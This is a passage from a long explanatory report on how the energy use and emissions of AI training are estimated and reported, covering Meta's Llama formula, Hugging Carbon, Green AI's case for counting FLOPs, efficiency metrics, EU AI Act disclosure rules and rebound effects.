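The first and fourth figures are from Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. The second is from *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, and the fifth follows from the formula in that paper. The third is from *Misinformation by Omission*. All five describe the same training run, and none is a mistake. A copying error has also affected GPT-3's figure, which the *BLOOM* paper lists as 502 tonnes instead of 552.

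### Llama and the assumption of full power

The formula in *LLaMA* is:

emissions = GPU-hours × GPU power × 1.1 × 0.385 kg per kWh

Meta's researchers used the US average carbon intensity for every model, wherever it was trained, to compare models as if they had been trained in the same data centre. Their figures, including the 183 tonnes for BLOOM, are therefore not the emissions of the actual runs.

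The LLaMA paper used the chip's rated maximum for GPU power, as its figure for OPT, an earlier Meta model, confirms. OPT trained on 992 A100s for 34 days, which at the rated 400 watts and a PUE of 1.1 comes to 356 MWh. Multiplying by the 231 grams per kWh of OPT's own grid gives the paper's 82 tonnes. The same method seems to explain the 2,290 tonnes that Meta disclosed for Llama 3. Raza and colleagues put its training at 7.7 million GPU-hours. At the H100's rated 700 watts, with the same PUE and the US average of 385 grams per kWh, the formula gives 2,283 tonnes.

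Meta's formula assumes that GPUs run at full power, which overstates their energy use. For Olmo 3's H100s in pretraining, a figure of 700 watts would have been 8–13% too high. The formula also leaves out the CPUs, the network and the rest of the computing equipment, which causes a larger error in the other direction. With the estimated overheads that Morrison and colleagues applied to Olmo 3, each GPU comes to about 1,300 watts, while Meta's formula gives 770. Meta's method would therefore give a total roughly 40% lower for an identical run.

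Even a measured figure can depend on an assumption. For *OLMo* (2024), an older Ai2 model, the researchers measured the power of one node (a server in the cluster) every 25 milliseconds, averaged it over the whole run and multiplied by the number of nodes. One of the two computers they used, LUMI in Finland, runs entirely on hydroelectric power. At an assumed 24 grams per kWh, the training there emitted 3.54 tonnes, but anyone who treats hydropower as carbon-free would report zero.

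Online calculators add further errors. Patterson and colleagues compared two of them with their own figures for GPT-3 and several Google models. Estimates from the ML Emissions Calculator ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times those figures, and estimates from Green Algorithms ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times.

### Estimating models that disclose little

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models, and most of the models there come with no energy data. *Hugging Carbon* covers the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. Only 292 of them have a usable emissions figure. Developers disclosed electricity use for 15 and the carbon intensity of the grid for five. The researchers used three methods, depending on how much the developers had published.

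For the best-documented models, they multiplied the GPU-hours by the chip's typical power, added allowances for the rest of the machine and applied a PUE of 1.2. If a developer had not published the GPU-hours, they worked them out from the number of operations, which for a text model is roughly:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A model with 7 billion weights that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. If an A100 reaches 35% of its peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second, the run takes about 214,000 GPU-hours. At 400 watts per GPU, the run uses about 85 MWh before overheads.

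Where they could estimate the operations but did not know the hardware, they fitted a statistical relationship to the better-documented models, in which ten times as many operations correspond to about 6.8 times the emissions. Where they knew only the number of weights, they fitted a cruder relationship, in which doubling the weights multiplies emissions by 2.7. Where they lacked even that, they used the average for comparable models.

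The total was about 60,000 tonnes as of August 2025, with a stated uncertainty of plus or minus 24,000 tonnes. The best-documented group accounted for 33% of it, the middle group for 60% and the group with the least information for 7%. The researchers assigned these groups uncertainties of 10%, 55% and 120%, and calculated an average weighted by share of about 40%. The correct average is 45%, or 27,000 tonnes. The total covers only the final training of released open models, so it leaves out development runs and closed models such as GPT-4.

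In one of two tests of their method, the researchers compared their estimates with figures disclosed by developers. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of those figures. This is weaker support than it appears, because some developers, including Meta, calculated their figures in much the same way. Agreement with those figures does not show that the estimates match metered energy use.

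In the second test, they hid some of the data for well-documented models and estimated the emissions again. The median error was 57% when they knew the number of operations and 99% when they knew only the number of weights. Estimating zero for every model would give an error of 100%, so the method based only on weights is barely informative for a typical individual model. That method supplies only 7% of the total, so its errors have little effect on the total.

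*Hugging Carbon* also attributes 66% of the uncertainty to the operations count, 27% to hardware and 7% to the grid. These shares mostly follow from the paper's assumption that the three inputs vary by 30%, 20% and 10%, since the squares of those numbers are in the proportion 64:29:7. A 10% error for the grid is also optimistic, because only 54 of the models have a disclosed training location.

Disclosed figures can be wrong too. The page for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B once listed its emissions as 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although training Cosmos-Reason1-7B took about 1% as many operations. The researchers excluded the number, and it no longer appears on the page. Another model's page listed 0.04 grams, about the emissions from one second of GPU time.

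### The largest recent models

The table labels a figure "measured" if it comes from power recorded during the run, "calculated" if it comes from multiplying known GPU-hours by an assumed power, and "guessed" if even the amount of computing is unknown.

| Model | Emissions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4,240–18,870 t | Guessed by outsiders |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (2024) | 8,930 t | Calculated by Meta |
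| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 545 t | Calculated by outsiders |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 1,354 t, from 3,500 MWh | Probably calculated by Meta |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights, pretraining (2025) | 472 t, from 1,423 MWh | GPU power measured, the rest calculated |

The GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 figures are from Raza and colleagues, who assume that hardware draws 60–80% of its rated power when no one has published a measurement. Meta seems to assume 100% in its disclosures. This difference could therefore account for a factor of up to 1.7 in the 16-fold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1.

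Outsiders don't have the data to calculate training energy or emissions for most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, note that the developers of several recent frontier models have not disclosed their full training compute, energy use or emissions. The newest model in their table of training energy is BLOOM, from 2022. If a developer discloses none of this information about a model, any emissions figure for that model is a guess.

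### How much each assumption matters

The effects in the table below multiply. A researcher who counts only the GPUs' energy, leaving out the rest of the machine, and assumes a PUE of 1.1 when the true value is 1.58 will report about 40% of the real energy, even if the GPU readings are perfectly accurate.

| Assumption | Typical effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One training run or a whole architecture search | Over 3,000× | Transformer (big), 2019 estimate |
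| Carbon intensity of the grid | 7.5×, and over 20× between some countries | GPT-3 and BLOOM |
| Full-size or small trial runs in a search | 19× | Google's search |
| Peak or actual speed of the chip | 5× | GPT-3 on V100s |
| Final run only, or development too | 1.5–5× | Ai2's models |
| Type of chip | 3.3× | P100 and TPU v2 |
| Training power only, or all operations and manufacturing | 2× | BLOOM |
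| GPUs only, or all computing equipment | 1.7× | Olmo 3 |
| Operations inferred from the number of weights alone | 60–80% either way | *Hugging Carbon* |
| Average or efficient data centre (PUE) | 1.4× | 1.58 and 1.10 |
| Rated or measured GPU power | 1.1× for busy GPUs, much more for idle ones | Olmo 3 pretraining |

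## What does Green AI propose, and is counting operations the right measure?

Outsiders could have avoided the worst of those errors if developers had reported which chips they used, their batch sizes and how many networks they trained. *Green AI*, by Schwartz, Dodge and two colleagues (2019), proposed making such disclosure routine and judging research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. All four worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which later published the energy accounts for Olmo 3. They recommended counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), but later researchers, including two of the original four, have criticised that measure.

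### Red AI and its equation

Schwartz and colleagues use the name Red AI for research that, in their word, "buys" better accuracy with massive computing power. They write the cost of a result, R, as:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the resources used to process one example, D is the number of examples in the training set, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments, which are training runs with different settings. The three are multiplied, so halving any one halves the total. If one image takes 2 joules, the dataset has a million images and the team tries 50 settings, the total is 100 MJ, or about 28 kWh.

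The equation leaves out the number of epochs, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. At 90 epochs per run, the same project would use 2,500 kWh. The omission matters for loss functions, which affect energy mainly through the number of epochs.

Each factor was growing when they wrote. BERT-large, a 2018 language model, was trained on 3 billion word pieces, and XLNet, which outperformed it, on 32 billion. Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one architecture search. XLNet also used a training objective that Schwartz and colleagues describe as needing more computation. Training XLNet took 512 of Google's TPU chips for 2.5 days, while BERT-large took 64 chips for four days, a fivefold difference in chip-days. Because XLNet also used about ten times as much data, the objective's share of the increase is unknown.

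### Evidence of diminishing returns

According to an OpenAI analysis that Schwartz and colleagues cite, the computing used for the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Accuracy rose much more slowly. ResNeXt, an image network, needs almost 35% more FLOPs than ResNet to score 0.5 points higher on ImageNet. When Facebook researchers trained an image classifier on up to 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, each further accuracy gain of the same size required multiplying the number of pictures by the same factor. Schwartz and colleagues report a similar pattern for the number of tuning experiments.

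These curves show that further gains in accuracy take more and more computing, but not that the extra computing is wasted. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten, however computing is measured. Half a point also matters more to a classifier that is wrong 2% of the time than to one that is wrong 40% of the time. Schwartz and colleagues don't claim that the extra computing is wasted. They call Red AI valuable but too dominant, and describe Green AI as an option for researchers rather than a rule.

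To show that AI research favors accuracy over efficiency, "Green AI" classified 60 papers from three leading conferences by their main claimed contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. Each percentage is probably based on only about 20 papers, but the gap between accuracy and efficiency is too wide for the small sample to explain.

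### Two motives and several proposals

Schwartz and colleagues have an environmental motive, reducing the carbon footprint of AI research, and a social one. Researchers without large budgets, particularly students and those in emerging economies, cannot reproduce or compete with results that need hundreds of chips. Their stated aim is for "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write papers good enough for the leading conferences. The two motives usually favour the same research, but not always. For example, moving a training run to Norway would cut its emissions without making the work any more accessible to researchers with small budgets.

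Green AI's main proposal is that researchers report the total computation behind a result, including every tuning run. It also recommends plotting accuracy against computation and against training set size, so that others can compare methods at a scale within their budget. It proposes that reviewers give credit for efficiency even when a method does not beat the best accuracy, and for well-written code that does the same job with less computation. It also encourages laboratories to keep releasing trained models so that others don't have to train them again.

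Researchers usually publish only the best of many runs, so a method can look better just because its inventors tried more settings. Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting the best score one would expect from a given number of trials. Suppose three random settings gave accuracies of 88%, 90% and 93%. One trial picked at random would average 90.3%, and the better of two random picks, allowing the same setting twice, would average 91.4%. Plotting this expected score against the number of trials for each method shows whether the methods' ranking depends on how much they are tuned.

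### Why they chose FLOPs

Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that stays the same in different laboratories, at different times and on different hardware. They weighed five.

| Measure | Advantage | What it hides or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | The quantity to reduce | The local grid and the time of day |
| Electricity | Does not depend on place or time | The hardware |
| Running time | Natural and easy to record | The hardware, the number of cores and other jobs on the machine |
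| Number of weights | Same on every machine; tracks memory use | How much work the network does with each weight |
| FLOPs | Same on every machine; follows from the network's design | Memory traffic, communication between chips and idle time |

Only the last two measures, the number of weights and FLOPs, pass the test in "Green AI". The paper rejects the number of weights because networks of similar size can do very different amounts of work. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has more weights than ResNet but needs far fewer FLOPs. That leaves FLOPs, which the paper also considers closely tied to energy and running time. It acknowledges that the count ignores memory use and that two programs for the same network can do different amounts of work.

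*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of training methods, notes that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition. Some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while others count them as two, which changes the total by a factor of two. Schwartz and colleagues wrote "FPO" instead of "FLOP" to avoid such confusion.

### When the measures contradict each other

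*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues at Google Research, 2021) criticizes relying on any single measure. It compares networks by weights, FLOPs and speed, and finds that the ranking often depends on the measure. Its simplest example is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, so larger patches mean a shorter sequence.

| Patch size (pixels) | Weights | FLOPs per image | Time per image |
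|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 ms |

The network with the most weights is the fastest, by a factor of 65. FLOPs track speed much better here, since they fall 84-fold over the same range. Dehghani and colleagues found that most measures agree when the networks are variants of one design.

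FLOPs can also mislead when comparing different designs. EfficientNets, a family of image networks whose designers used an automated search to keep FLOPs low, gave the best accuracy for a given number of FLOPs or weights, but Swin Transformers were better for a given speed on a V100 GPU. Similarly, a 48-layer transformer looked clearly better than a shallower one with wider layers that needed about the same number of FLOPs. Its advantage largely disappeared when Dehghani and colleagues compared speed, because a chip has to finish one layer before starting the next but can do the work within a wide layer in parallel.

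They also criticize running time as a measure, because a team can report a short training time by choosing settings that learn quickly and then stall at a lower accuracy. For the same reason, they reject the claim that a new method is "almost as good" with a fraction of the training resources, unless the researchers have also tuned the old method to use few resources. They advise plotting quality against every available measure and limiting any claim to the exact setup tested.

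The main experiments measure speed, not energy, so they do not directly test how well FLOPs predict electricity use. Other evidence does, including the A100 figures, which show the energy per FLOP varying 18-fold within one chip. FLOPs are less misleading when two loss functions share the same backbone, because total FLOPs are then nearly proportional to the number of training steps, which is usually what differs. They become misleading again when the loss itself uses much of the energy, as in segmentation or small language models.

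### Correcting FLOPs, or fixing the hardware

One response is to keep counting operations but correct the count for the hardware. A team led by Andrea Asperti measured convolutional layers on a laptop GPU and found that layers with equal FLOPs took very different times, because the chip can spread work across a large image more easily than across a large filter. They multiplied the FLOPs by a correction factor fitted to their measurements. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, which has 16 times as many cores. Equal FLOPs again gave unequal times, but the correction worked poorly. Running time on the newer card jumped and oscillated as layers grew, and the formula generally underestimated these effects even with its constants refitted.

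Their replication also lacked some information about the original study. The study did not name the software library or the driver version, and its code multiplied every prediction by 0.0375 without explanation.

Some of the Green AI researchers kept the hardware constant instead. Peng, Cao and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Dodge and Smith, concede in *Efficiency Pentathlon* that FLOPs are a poor indicator of speed and energy. They set up a server that runs researchers' submitted code one job at a time and reports five measures: throughput, latency, memory use, number of weights, and energy, from a meter on the power cable with a stated error of 1.2%. Because every model runs on the same machine, differences in hardware don't affect the comparison.

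This is the closest thing to a reply, but it gives up on a single hardware-independent number, and a ranking on its shared server's two RTX 8000 GPUs might not hold on other chips. It also covers only inference, since the server could not run a week of training for everyone who asked.

*Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) describes energy as an excellent measure of the footprint of one experiment on one machine, but a bad measure of a method's general efficiency, because energy use depends on the machine. A researcher therefore needs a run's kilowatt-hours to know its effect on the climate, but needs kilowatt-hours from several machines to know whether the method will save energy elsewhere. FLOPs can help explain why those measurements differ.

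### Accuracy per kilowatt-hour

None of the five measures includes the quality of the result. Dividing accuracy by energy would include it, and Miller-Golub and colleagues recommend this ratio, "accuracy per kWh", for comparing loss functions. The figures below are invented and describe four runs that train a network to sort images into ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Run | Energy | Accuracy | Accuracy points per kWh |
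|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kWh | 40% | 40 |
| B | 4 kWh | 80% | 20 |
| C | 6 kWh | 78% | 13 |
| D | 10 kWh | 92% | 9.2 |

Run A has by far the highest ratio, although fewer than half of its predictions are correct. An untrained network would score even higher, because it gets 10% accuracy for almost no energy and the ratio has no upper limit. The ratio also ranks C above D, although nobody should choose C when B is more accurate and uses less energy.

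The same thing happens with real data. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024), in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, based a procedure on this ratio. They compared LeNet, a small image network, with a Bayesian version that learns a range of plausible values for each weight. They trained five sizes of each network under four stopping rules (50 epochs, a target accuracy, early stopping and an energy budget) and averaged the ratios so that no single rule would decide the result. LeNet scored 4.5 times as high as the Bayesian network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 5.2 times as high on the photographs of CIFAR-10.

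The ratio fell during training in every case because energy use keeps accumulating while accuracy levels off. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, the smallest LeNet reached 63.5% accuracy and the largest 79.6%, yet the smallest had a 42% higher ratio. Averaging over stopping rules still favors less accurate networks that use little energy.

LeNet's lead is probably large enough to be real, but the data don't support finer conclusions. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher's conclusion that the gap between the networks widens on harder tasks depends partly on what looks like a misplaced decimal point. One entry for the Bayesian network on MNIST lists about a tenth of the energy of its neighbours, and correcting it raises the MNIST ratio from 4.5 to 4.9, close to the 5.2 for CIFAR-10. Their energy figure is also a sum of power readings in watts, which is proportional to energy only if the readings are evenly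 spaced. When they doubled the training to 100 epochs, the Bayesian network's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.54 to 1.80 (in millionths). Its accuracy improved by only a few points, so twice the energy should have nearly halved the score. They attribute the changed rankings to overtraining, but inconsistent energy readings explain this change better.

A more flexible ratio gives accuracy an adjustable weight. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Cycle Energy Consumption Benchmark for Low-Carbon Computer Vision*, define a score they call Greeness:

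G = accuracy^τ / (training energy + number of uses × energy per use)

A higher exponent τ penalises low accuracy more. In the invented example, counting training energy only, run A wins when τ is 1, A and B tie at 2, B wins at 4, and D wins at 8. The winner therefore depends on the exponent, and no experiment can show which exponent is right. Li, Jiang and colleagues use 2. With that value and 500 million uses, the image network VGG16 scores higher than ResNet-18, which is 3 points more accurate but uses 44% more energy in total. The exponent would have to be about 9 to reverse the order.

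The denominator is more useful than the exponent because it shows when extra training saves more energy than it uses. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger one, which took 287 Wh in total, compared with 139 Wh for plain VGG16. The small network then used about a third less energy per image and was slightly more accurate, so it recovers the extra training energy after about 490 million images.

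### Trade-off curves

Instead of combining accuracy and energy into a ratio, a researcher can plot one against the other. A run is Pareto-optimal if no other run is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the Pareto front is the set of such runs. In the invented example, A, B and D are on the front, and C is not, because B beats it on both measures. The choice among the runs on the front depends on the accuracy needed. Someone who needs at least 75% accuracy would choose B, and someone who needs 90% would choose D. Run A remains on the plot, but readers can see its 40% accuracy, which they couldn't see from a ratio alone.

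*Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey whose authors include Schwartz and Dodge, calls this a principled way to describe such trade-offs. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues built ECOpt, a program that searches for the front automatically. The user lists the settings to vary, such as the number of layers. ECOpt tests a spread of combinations, then fits a statistical model that predicts the accuracy and energy use of untested ones, and uses the predictions to choose what to try next. On CIFAR-10 it trained 200 of 7,680 possible networks in about an hour and found seven on the front. The energy figure is for inference, so the front does not show which network takes the least energy to train.

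The network at one end of the front had 76.1% accuracy and processed 20.1 images per joule, while the one at the other end had 47.2% accuracy and processed 22.8. The second network used about 12% less energy per image but was 29 points less accurate. Four of the networks in between ranged from 54.8% to 66.5% accuracy, but their energy efficiency differed by only 0.5%. Repeated measurements varied by up to 1.5%, so three of those four may be on the front because of measurement noise, which can look like a trade-off when the front is drawn without error bars.

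In the same search, energy use had a correlation of 0.26 with FLOPs and 0.79 with running time. When a researcher has no energy meter, running time on a fixed machine is probably a better substitute than FLOPs.

*Tug of Watts* raises a different objection, that a front gives little information about the models that are not on it. A hospital might prefer a model just behind the front because it fits on the hospital's existing computers. The paper therefore favours ranking every model with scores that combine accuracy and energy. Plotting all the runs and marking the front answers most of this objection without having to choose how to weight accuracy against energy.

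### Energy to a target, or quality for a fixed budget

A life-cycle assessment compares products by a functional unit, the service that each one provides, as Clemm, Wimalawarne and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Green AI*. For a car, the usual unit is a kilometre driven. For a training method, it could be one network that reaches 90% accuracy on a given test. If one loss function produces a network with 92% accuracy and another produces one with 78%, their raw energy totals are not comparable because the two networks do not provide the same service.

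Energy to target, the measure that You and colleagues used to compare batch sizes and power limits, follows this rule. Its weakness is that the result depends on the target chosen. Dehghani and colleagues point out that method A may reach one accuracy twice as fast as method B, yet reach a slightly higher accuracy later than B or not at all. The result may also change with a different network. Reporting the energy to several targets reduces the problem, and reporting it for every accuracy gives the trade-off curve again. Each point on that curve should come from a run planned for its length, since a long run cut short never reaches the lowest learning rates.

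The opposite approach is to fix the budget and compare quality. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) did this for methods proposed to speed up the training of the language models BERT and T5, including some that skip examples the model already handles well. The gains vanished when the methods were compared with ordinary training whose learning rate fell to its final value within the same budget. To compare runs on different computers, they converted all running times to those of one reference machine.

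Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher object that a faster method may finish learning early and waste the rest of a fixed budget, which would hide its advantage. This can happen with a large budget, which is a reason to test several budgets. But it would not explain why a method fails to beat the baseline at a small budget, where faster learning should help most.

### What a fair comparison must report

The items below are the minimum for checking a claim that one training method uses less energy than another.

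| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Chips, how many, whether other jobs shared the machine, library and driver versions | Two cards of one model can differ by up to 10% in their readings |
| Seeds | Number of repeats, and the spread of energy as well as accuracy | Time to a target can vary by 14% between identical runs |
| Stopping rule | The rule, the planned length and the epochs each run lasted | A run that stops learning early looks efficient |
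| Tuning budget | Number of trials for each method, including the baseline, and their total energy | Extra tuning can make a method look better than it is |
| Meter | The tool and its version, the parts of the machine it covers, and whether the total includes PUE or idle power | Software often misses 10–30% of a machine's energy |
| Grid | Kilowatt-hours first, then the carbon intensity used, with its place and date | The same run can emit 7 kg in Norway and 160 kg in India |

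The studies of loss functions usually omit how many epochs each run lasted and how much energy use varied between seeds, though both are easy to report. A tracker such as CodeCarbon is already running, so the training program only has to save the energy used so far each time it checks the validation score. From that log, a reader could work out the energy used per step, per run and to reach any target score. Testing whether a loss still saves energy on a shorter schedule would take further runs.

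## Has Green AI changed practice, and does efficiency reduce total energy use?

Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers to report how much computation each result took. Since then, many more researchers have studied AI's energy use, but most developers still publish no figure for their own models. Data centres' electricity use has kept rising, and critics of Green AI argue that efficiency alone can't reduce total energy use.

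### How often developers report energy

*A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) found 98 studies on the environmental sustainability of AI, 76% of them published since 2020. Yearly publications rose from seven in 2019 to 20 in 2020. Company researchers took part in only 23% of the studies.

These studies report energy savings of 13% to 115%. Nobody can save more than 100% of a run's energy, so some researchers probably divided the saving by the reduced energy use instead of the original. For example, cutting a run from 215 kWh to 100 kWh saves 53%, but dividing the 115 kWh difference by 100 kWh gives 115%.

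Rojahn and Grum (2025), in a later review also titled *Green AI*, counted 6 articles on AI's energy use and its measurement from 2019 and 24 from 2024. Both reviews cover only papers about the subject, so neither shows what share of ordinary AI papers report their energy use, the share Schwartz and colleagues wanted to change.

Model releases give a better test of whether practice has changed. Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. Before 2019, no developer stated energy use or emissions, though 17% disclosed enough for an outsider to estimate them, for example by giving the amount of training computation. Direct statements peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then dropped steeply. By early 2025, most new models again came with no usable information. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the reversal to the spread of commercial, proprietary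 models after 2022. The 10% is a high estimate because it includes figures that developers calculated from a chip's rated power.

Other counts use different samples, so the table shows how rare the figures are but not a trend.

| What the researchers counted | Date | Share with a stated energy or emissions figure |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010–2018 | 0% |
| Notable models | 2022 | 10% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | May 2025 | 2% |
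| All models on Hugging Face | 2025 | Under 0.2% |
| Hugging Face models with over 5,000 downloads | 2025 | 6% |
| 39 models tested for the German public sector | 2026 | 15% |

OpenRouter passes requests to language models from many developers. In the month that Luccioni and colleagues examined, 84% of its text went through models with no environmental information. The Hugging Face counts are from *Hugging Carbon*. The 0.2% looks worse than it is because many of the site's two million entries are copies or converted versions that involved no new training.

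The German figure is from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models that also scores their documentation. On average, the models' documentation covered 97% of the items on architecture and 11.5% of those on computation and energy. Only six developers' documents gave energy consumption, while eight described a method for measuring it.

Companies differ in what they disclose about the energy use and emissions of their AI models. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Meta publishes GPU-hours, hardware and emissions for each Llama release. Google publishes the energy used per prompt in its Gemini apps, but its reporting tool for cloud customers leaves out training. Microsoft's dashboard does not separate AI services from the rest of its cloud. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, that disclosed none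 of the key information on environmental impact.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must document, including each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Developers who don't know this figure may estimate it from the amount of computation used. The obligation took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models already on the market when the obligation began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

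Developers can meet the requirement by following a voluntary code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has a box for training energy in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, and another for how it was measured or estimated. Developers who lack critical information from their cloud or hardware supplier may enter "N/A" if they state what is missing. MLex's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, criticised the code for lacking enforceable energy requirements.

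The public does not see the completed form, so every developer could comply without publishing an energy figure. The AI Office receives the figure only on request and must treat it as confidential. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it. For the model's use after training, the form requires a count of operations on a benchmark task instead of energy, and that count has the same weaknesses as any FLOP count.

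The rules also do not yet specify what an energy figure must include. Article 40 of the EU AI Act provides for standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but these have not yet been delivered, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Standards for high-risk AI systems are also late, and the EU gave this as one reason for amending the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Without a common method, one developer can report GPU energy alone while another includes the whole data centre.

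### Standards and labels

From April to May 2026, the European Commission consulted developers on measuring AI energy use, for a study that could lead to an energy and emissions label (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for a label under the AI Act. In March, the Commission's *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026) announced a separate draft regulation that would rate data centres rather than models.

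The standards and labels now available are voluntary. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists 13 initiatives, including software tools and two companies' own reports. These are the main ones that set out a method:

| Initiative | Organisation | Covers training? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| L.1801 | ITU and ETSI, two telecommunications standards bodies | Yes | Method for assessing the full life cycle |
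| P7100 | IEEE, an engineers' association | Yes | Measures of energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency |
| Spec 2314 | AFNOR, the French standards body | Yes | Calculation methods and rules for environmental claims |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Green Software Foundation | Yes | Emissions per unit of service |
| TR 20226 | ISO and IEC | No | Technical report on possible measures |
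| AI Energy Score | Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon | No | Label and public ranking |

The only label on the list, AI Energy Score, covers inference, so a researcher choosing between two training methods has tools and draft methods to consult but no label.

### How efficiency can increase energy use

Better reporting might lead developers to train more efficiently, yet their total energy use could still rise. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more economical steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption. Efficient engines made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it.

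Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes two forms. In a direct rebound, people use the same system more because it has become more efficient. In an indirect rebound, they spend the time or money saved on something else that uses resources.

According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls. A simple model shows how the two combine. Energy use E equals the amount of computing people use, Q, divided by the efficiency η, which is the computing done per unit of energy. If the price of computing falls in proportion to the efficiency gain, and ε is the elasticity of demand, then Q grows as η^ε and:

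E ∝ η^(ε − 1)

The table shows what happens when efficiency improves tenfold.

| Elasticity (ε) | Computing used | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.1× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the rebound cancels only part of the saving, so energy use still falls by 68%. If the elasticity is above 1, energy use rises, which economists call backfire. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) notes that some authors deny that backfire happens, but considers it at least a reasonable hypothesis. The argument about AI is therefore largely about the size of the elasticity.

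The model overestimates the rebound when electricity is only part of the price. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, and chips and buildings make up the rest. A tenfold gain in energy efficiency then lowers the price by only 9%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people would use just 15% more computing, and energy use would fall by 88%.

A loss function that halves the number of training steps halves both chip time and electricity use. This nearly halves the cost of a run, which gives researchers a strong reason to train more. A lower power limit saves electricity but makes the run take more chip time, so it gives them little reason to train more.

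Many researchers work in conditions close to an elasticity of 1. If a university's computing cluster has a queue, any GPU-hours that one project saves go to the next job, and the cluster uses about as much electricity as before. The university still completes more research for the same energy, which serves Schwartz and colleagues' social aim but not their environmental one.

### The case against relying on efficiency

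Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency is Not Enough*, give three reasons why efficient machine learning may not be environmentally sustainable. Computing efficiency does not guarantee energy or carbon efficiency. Efficiency can have unexpected effects on emissions over a model's life, including the rebound effect. Focusing on efficiency also leaves out environmental impacts other than the carbon from electricity, such as those of making the hardware.

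Energy per FLOP varies 18-fold within one A100, so a method can reduce FLOPs and still use more electricity, which supports the first point. Better measurement would fix that problem but not the second, because accurately metering every training run does not show how many runs will follow.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford extended the argument in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). *Expert Assessment* cites their work for the view that commercial incentives strongly influence the rebound in AI, and argues that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in larger markets and more production, which raises total resource use. This is plausible for companies competing to build the most capable model, because they tend to use cheaper computing to train a bigger one. But "systematically" is a strong word when nobody has measured the size of the effect, and the same companies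 would probably have expanded to some extent without the gains.

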